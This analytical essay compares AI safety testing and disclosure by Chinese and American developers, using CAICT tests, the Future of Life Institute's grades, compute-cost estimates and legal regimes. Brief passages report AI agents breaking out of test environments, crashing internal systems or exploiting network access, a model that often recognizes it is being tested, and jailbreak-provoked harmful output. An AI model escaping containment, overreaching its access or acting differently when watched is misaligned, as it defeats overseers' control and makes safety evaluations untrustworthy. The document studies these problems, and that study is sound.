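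In July 2025 CAICT, a state body, published safety and security tests of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable", its lowest risk category, three low risk, nine medium and two high. By its standards, 11 of the 15 carried at least a medium risk, so CAICT does publish unfavorable results about Chinese models.

But CAICT withheld most of the models' names, so a bank choosing a programming model can't learn from the published counts which two to avoid, and a researcher can't tell whether one company's models did consistently worse than another's. CAICT included no American models in this group either, so the results don't show how Chinese models compare with foreign ones.

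CAICT did name DeepSeek in a joint test with Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. They found that 6% of R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. In a separate test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT needs companies to volunteer for its tests, and would probably lose participants if it published every failure under the developer's name.

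### Grades for companies, and what they leave out

Other organizations assess companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the nonprofit's money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi in Beijing, used evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June to give grades from A+ to F, each in the areas they knew.

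| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, where the experts looked at whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check. They did best on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI. That area depends heavily on scores on public safety tests, but it also covers watermarks, privacy, past incidents and military work, so it isn't a pure measure of safeguards. China's labelling law may have helped with watermarks. Even so, the gap between Chinese and American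 companies was much smaller in how their models behaved than in what they disclosed.

The institute says it can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they publish. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. Separate indicators also reward companies for answering the survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organized. The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

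The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 had a published result for that specific model, and nine had one by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

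The 3.6% figure sounds worse than it is. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and didn't count a flagship's result towards its smaller versions. A developer that thoroughly tested only its main model and released it in ten sizes would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages or treating a missing result as proof that no test was done. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers.

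Counting by company avoids this problem and gives a similar result. Concordia AI found in 2025 that nine of 13 leading Chinese developers had published technical reports, but only three included specific safety results. None had published results on weapons or loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). Over a year later, SemiAnalysis found no leading Chinese text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

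### What would more testing cost?

Graylin's contacts in Chinese AI blamed weak safety work partly on the chip shortage, and several argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power. None of them names a laboratory that dropped a particular test in Graylin and colleagues' account, so the argument depends on how much computing power the tests would need.

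The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3 is a demanding example. It allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, or a billion tokens in all. DeepSeek says a single Huawei card produces about 6,800 tokens a second when running V4.1 Flash. At that speed:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 6,800 ≈ 147,000 seconds, or 41 hours on one card

V4.1 Flash is a fast model, with many users sharing each card. A large model working on long tasks might be fifty times slower, in which case the test would take about 2,000 card-hours. That is still less than 0.1% of the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3.

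A developer that took safety seriously would run tests on biology, chemistry and deception as well as hacking, and would repeat them on several versions of the model during training. A hundred tests of this size would take about 200,000 card-hours, or 7% of V3's training run. If the model failed a test, the developer would have to retrain it and test it again, adding to the total. After release, screening conversations with a second model uses more computing power for as long as the service runs. A laboratory already turning customers away would find the computing power for all this hard to spare, so the scarcity argument has some force here.

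Chip scarcity is a much weaker explanation for the failures that outsiders have documented. DeepSeek could have tested V4 against a publicly known jailbreak with a few hundred prompts. The three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index could write a safety framework or a whistleblower policy without using any chips, yet the institute found neither at any of them. The institute also looks for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether people can do more harm with a model than without it. These trials mostly require volunteers, specialists and time.

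### Comparing laboratories with more chips and fewer

The best-supplied Chinese developers don't seem to have the safest models, though we would expect them to if chip scarcity were the main cause of weaker safeguards. The evidence is limited because companies keep their chip stocks secret. Tencent is one of China's richest technology companies and has its own cloud business, but in Concordia AI's first report the biological risk index of its Hunyuan models rose steeply, while that of MiniMax, a much smaller start-up, peaked and then fell.

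Zhipu, which has trained models on Huawei chips, is another company that doesn't fit the chip-scarcity explanation well. CAISI thought its GLM-5.2 may be more robust than other Chinese open models, and the company also signed the Seoul commitments early and released GLM-5.3 in stages. Perhaps its managers care more about safety, or want foreign customers to think they do. A few companies can't settle the question, but Zhipu shows that a Chinese developer can do relatively well on safety without the best hardware.

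The trend over time also counts against the argument. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell in three of the four areas during a year when all three developers complained about chip shortages. Chinese institutions were also publishing 26 papers a month on frontier AI safety by mid-2025, up from 11 a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea. This shows that people in China found ways to work on safety during the shortage, but not that companies had computing power to spare, because much academic safety research needs only a downloaded model and a few chips.

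Some American labs have neglected safety even though they have far more chips than Chinese labs. xAI built one of the world's largest AI clusters in Memphis, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research into controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned the following May and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had plenty of chips by any Chinese standard, but its managers used them for other work.

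That is the clearest account in any of these cases of safety work running short of chips. It supports half of what Graylin's contacts said, that safety researchers can lose out when everyone in a laboratory wants the same hardware. But more hardware may not help them if managers always have a more urgent use for it.

### Competition and law as rival explanations

Competition could lead labs in both countries to cut corners on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some cited what competitors might do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody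 had a clear answer. So a Chinese lab that is behind and an American lab that is ahead can both conclude that they have no time for longer tests.

The law better explains why published policies differ. The institute reports that the five American companies in its index published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached. Chinese law doesn't require companies to publish such frameworks. In an interview that ChinAI summarizes, Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says Chinese rules don't require regular attempts to break frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

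Legal pressure also has limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published policies of twelve developers and found many of the commitments too vague to check. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. American companies are clearly ahead of Chinese ones in publishing policies, but an outsider couldn't tell from most of those policies when the company would stop.

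Where Chinese law makes demands, Chinese companies meet them and sometimes lead. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous edition of the index praised China's binding rules on labels and incident reports. The reviewers thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. V4 Pro fits this pattern, since it does well only on the direct requests that the content test measures. A chip shortage could also produce this result, because attacks take more runs to test than direct requests do.

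The best-known companies with the most chips tend to have the best grades. They also have more staff, more business customers, more journalists watching them and stricter laws to obey, and any of these could be the cause. Following one laboratory as its chip supply changes would be more informative. DeepSeek is a good candidate because it has new money and plans to install many Huawei chips. If its next models resist known jailbreaks much better, Graylin's contacts will have a stronger case, though new investors and foreign customers might also have asked for the improvement.

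### Safety work inside the companies

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and already consider the existing rules burdensome. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view. Its panel thought the grades of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek reflected Chinese regulation more than the companies' own initiative, and described leaving the largest risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Graylin relied on private conversations and the institute on public documents, so their agreement lends the view some support. DeepSeek also added safety results to its R1 paper only after reviewers asked, which is consistent with this view.

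Some of the companies do more than the minimum. The institute credits Zhipu with some useful systems for responding to incidents and for managing the risks of its own staff using its models. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds Qwen and a company-wide security team. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models, and screens its training data with automatic filters and human review.

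Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department. ByteDance had already been one of the largest renters of foreign chips for years, so it presumably had the resources to set one up earlier. The summer's break-outs by American AI agents or the new national framework seem more likely to have prompted the move than a sudden surplus of hardware. The department's importance will depend on whether it can delay a release, which its creation alone doesn't show.

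Outsiders can't easily find out how many people such a team has, what share of the chips it gets, or whether managers have ever overruled it. Incidents are also hard to track. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that many laboratories have no whistleblower policy. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-outs.

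Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for similar admissions. He found reports of agents that had crashed internal systems or exploited network access that their test environments allowed, but none of agents that had broken out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outsider. Either no such incident had happened, or nobody had published it. Zhipu tried to be more open by publishing a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Companies that want to disclose more may need official permission.

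Even direct tests can give misleading results, because models may recognize that they are being tested. Neo Research gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for recognizing tests, according to The Next Web.

Missing results are even harder to interpret. A company that publishes nothing may have tested its model and kept the results private, tested it and ignored the results, or never tested it. More chips would help only in the last case, and only if the company skipped testing because it lacked chips.
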